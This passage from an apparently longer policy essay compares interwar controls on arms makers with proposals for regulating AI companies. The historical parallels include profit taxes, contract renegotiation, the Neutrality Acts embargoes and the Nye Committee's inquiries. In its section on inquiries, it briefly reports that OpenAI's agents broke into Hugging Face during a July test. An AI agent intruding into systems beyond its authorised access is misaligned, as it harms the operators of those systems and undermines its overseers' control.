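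An excess-profits tax takes a share of any profit above an estimated normal level, which is based on a company's past earnings or the capital invested in it. It applies to the whole company, so the Treasury does not have to decide whether an expense belongs to a destroyer or a lighthouse tender. But it can encourage waste, because a company that loses most of each extra dollar to tax has less reason to save one. Carter Glass, who later denounced Nye, made this argument as Treasury secretary in 1919, when he called for the repeal of the wartime tax because it "encourages wasteful expenditure", according to Time's *Taxes Coming Up*.

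From 1942 American officials also reopened war contracts and recovered profits that looked excessive in hindsight. *The Control of War Profits in the United States and Canada* (Withrow, 1942) contrasts this with Canada's attempt to prevent such profits through careful purchasing. The American method reduced companies' average profit before tax from 18.5 to 10.8 per cent of sales. The government's real gain was smaller, since it would have taxed much of that money anyway. Lincoln Electric gave back $3.25 million for 1942, but after tax this cost the company only about $600,000.

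The GAO, Congress's audit office, reviewed the Vinson–Trammell Act in *Profit Limitation Legislation* (1981). It called the act outdated and unworkable but still wanted some limit on profits ready for an emergency.

A similar limit on military AI contracts would be even harder to enforce. A developer may spend billions of dollars training a model and then sell it to both banks and the Pentagon. Accountants could defend assigning almost any share of the training cost to the Pentagon's contract. The limit would also barely affect a company like Anthropic, which earns little from government.

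Most proposals for AI therefore deal with a company's total profits or sales. In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), O'Keefe, Cihon and colleagues suggested that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of their profits if these become enormous relative to the world economy. OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it limited its first investors' returns to 100 times their investment. It dropped its limits on investors' returns when it restructured in October 2025, before profits were large enough to test the promise.

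In May 2025 Amodei suggested that governments might take about 3 per cent of AI companies' revenue, with people who lose their jobs to AI in mind. The shipbuilders' critics would have recognised one advantage of a tax on revenue, which is that a company can't reduce it by inflating its costs. But it would apply equally to a model that helps doctors and one that helps choose targets, so it would do little to discourage military work. The government's 25 per cent tariff on Nvidia's H200s singles out sales to a rival, but it also gives the Treasury a reason to want more of those sales.

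### Embargoes and the Neutrality Acts

Many Americans believed that selling arms to the Allies had helped draw their country into the First World War. The Neutrality Act of 1935 barred American companies from shipping arms to any side in a foreign war once the president proclaimed that the war existed. Roosevelt's State Department had wanted the power to choose which side to embargo, but Congress refused. A second act in 1936 also banned loans to countries at war, and a third in 1937 extended the rules to civil wars.

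Historians widely criticise these laws for helping aggressors. A country that plans an attack can build its own arms industry or stockpile weapons beforehand. Its victim is more likely to need weapons from abroad after the fighting starts, so an embargo on both sides hurts the victim more.

Italy's invasion of Ethiopia in October 1935 was the embargo's first test. Roosevelt applied it to both countries, but Italy made its own weapons and Ethiopia had almost no arms industry. The law also didn't cover oil, which Italy needed, so Roosevelt could only ask American companies not to sell it.

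In January 1937 Congress banned arms exports to Spain, where General Franco was fighting the elected government. Germany and Italy were arming Franco, so the ban mostly hurt the government. Texaco, Ford and General Motors sold Franco's side oil and trucks on credit, which the ban allowed because these were civilian goods. By 1938 Nye himself was proposing to let the Spanish government buy American arms.

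When Japan invaded China in July 1937, Roosevelt avoided the same result by never proclaiming that a war existed. China depended on imported weapons, and Japan did not. After Germany attacked Poland in September 1939, the embargo stopped Britain and France from receiving American arms. Congress lifted it in November, on condition that buyers paid cash and carried the goods in their own ships. Britain and France could ship the goods because they controlled the Atlantic.

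It is harder to show that the embargoes decided any of these wars. Ethiopia could not have afforded many American weapons, and Britain and France also refused to arm the Spanish government. But the laws probably made resistance harder, and could have given Germany some reason to expect that its enemies would get little American help.

The Neutrality Acts were also poorly suited to stopping arms races, because the embargo began only when a war did. Until then, American companies could sell to both sides of a rivalry. A country that expected to lose its supplier once war began even had a reason to buy earlier.

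American chip controls work differently, since they apply in peacetime and single out China. The nearest thing to an impartial embargo on AI came in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models to every country, including allies. China has its own AI developers, so a lasting ban would probably have done more harm to countries that rely on American models than to China. Similarly, an American halt to developing new models, without an agreement with China, might make the race less intense, but it would also give China time to catch up.

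### Inquiries and voluntary promises

Congress learned about Boeing's letter on Canton and Nanking only because Nye's committee subpoenaed company files. AI companies now face inquiries too. A Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. That month Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, whose agents had broken into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a test in July.

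The FTC can demand internal documents, as the Nye Committee could. The committee printed much of what it found, but the FTC usually keeps documents confidential unless it brings a case. Axios describes the FTC's investigation as being about AI safety, and Hawley's is about a break-in, so neither seems likely to look closely at what the companies have told governments about China.

An inquiry into that question would need the drafts of the companies' 2025 submissions. It should ask whether OpenAI wanted relief from copyright law before DeepSeek gave it a new argument, and what OpenAI's staff privately thought of that argument. It would also need the Pentagon's plans from before its July 2025 agreements, to compare with what the Pentagon later bought. Nye's staff had little reason to publish dull documents, but investigators should publish them along with the damaging ones.

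On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

Voluntary access can still reveal something important, as it did when Vickers-Armstrongs opened its files to the Royal Commission. But the commission had no other company's files to compare with them. Under the accord, an auditor could compare companies, because six competitors signed it.

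An outside auditor is of limited use if the companies decide what counts as a failure. The shipbuilders of 1934 accepted that the Treasury would audit them and began agreeing on how to define a cost. AI companies could do something similar by writing the safety tests that their auditors apply. An audit of safety controls would also leave out lobbying and military sales unless the auditor's instructions included them.
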